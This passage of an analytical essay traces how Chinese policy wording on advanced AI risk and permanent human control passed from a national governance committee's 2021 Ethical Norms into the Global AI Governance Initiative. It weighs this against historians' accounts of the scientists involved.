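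One likely loss is the phrase about AI always developing in a direction good for humankind, which later appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative. That phrase does not mention advanced AI, and its drafters could easily have found a substitute.

Singer and colleagues' history is consistent with a shared cause. In their account, concern about catastrophic risk began with a few Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, appeared in policy with the Ethical Norms of 2021, and spread through international meetings until the same circle of scientists built the association. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents but do not mention the clause. Sheehan also calls the Ethical Norms the first hint of such concerns in policy.

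Both accounts probably start a little late. The committee had asked for research on the risks of more advanced AI 27 months before it issued the norms, although it did not mention keeping such AI under human control then. Still, if the people Singer and colleagues interviewed had seen the clause as a turning point, they would very likely have mentioned it.

The Ethical Norms are the best evidence that the committee influenced official language. The committee's demand in the Norms for permanent human control appears word for word in the Initiative, and Xi repeated it in 2026. This shows that the government could adopt the committee's wording, which makes it more notable that it did not also adopt the words about higher-level AI.

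The committee alone cannot be the shared cause, because Yao, Gao and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister who speaks for the association, did not belong to it. Fu had led work on her own AI principles in 2019, and the AI safety framework was drafted under a different agency. The United Nations published 40 candidates for its scientific panel on AI in early 2026, and the two Chinese scientists among them were Song Haitao and Wang Jian, according to Fudan University's *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Neither had been on the governance committee, so even in international work on AI risk its members were only part of a wider group.
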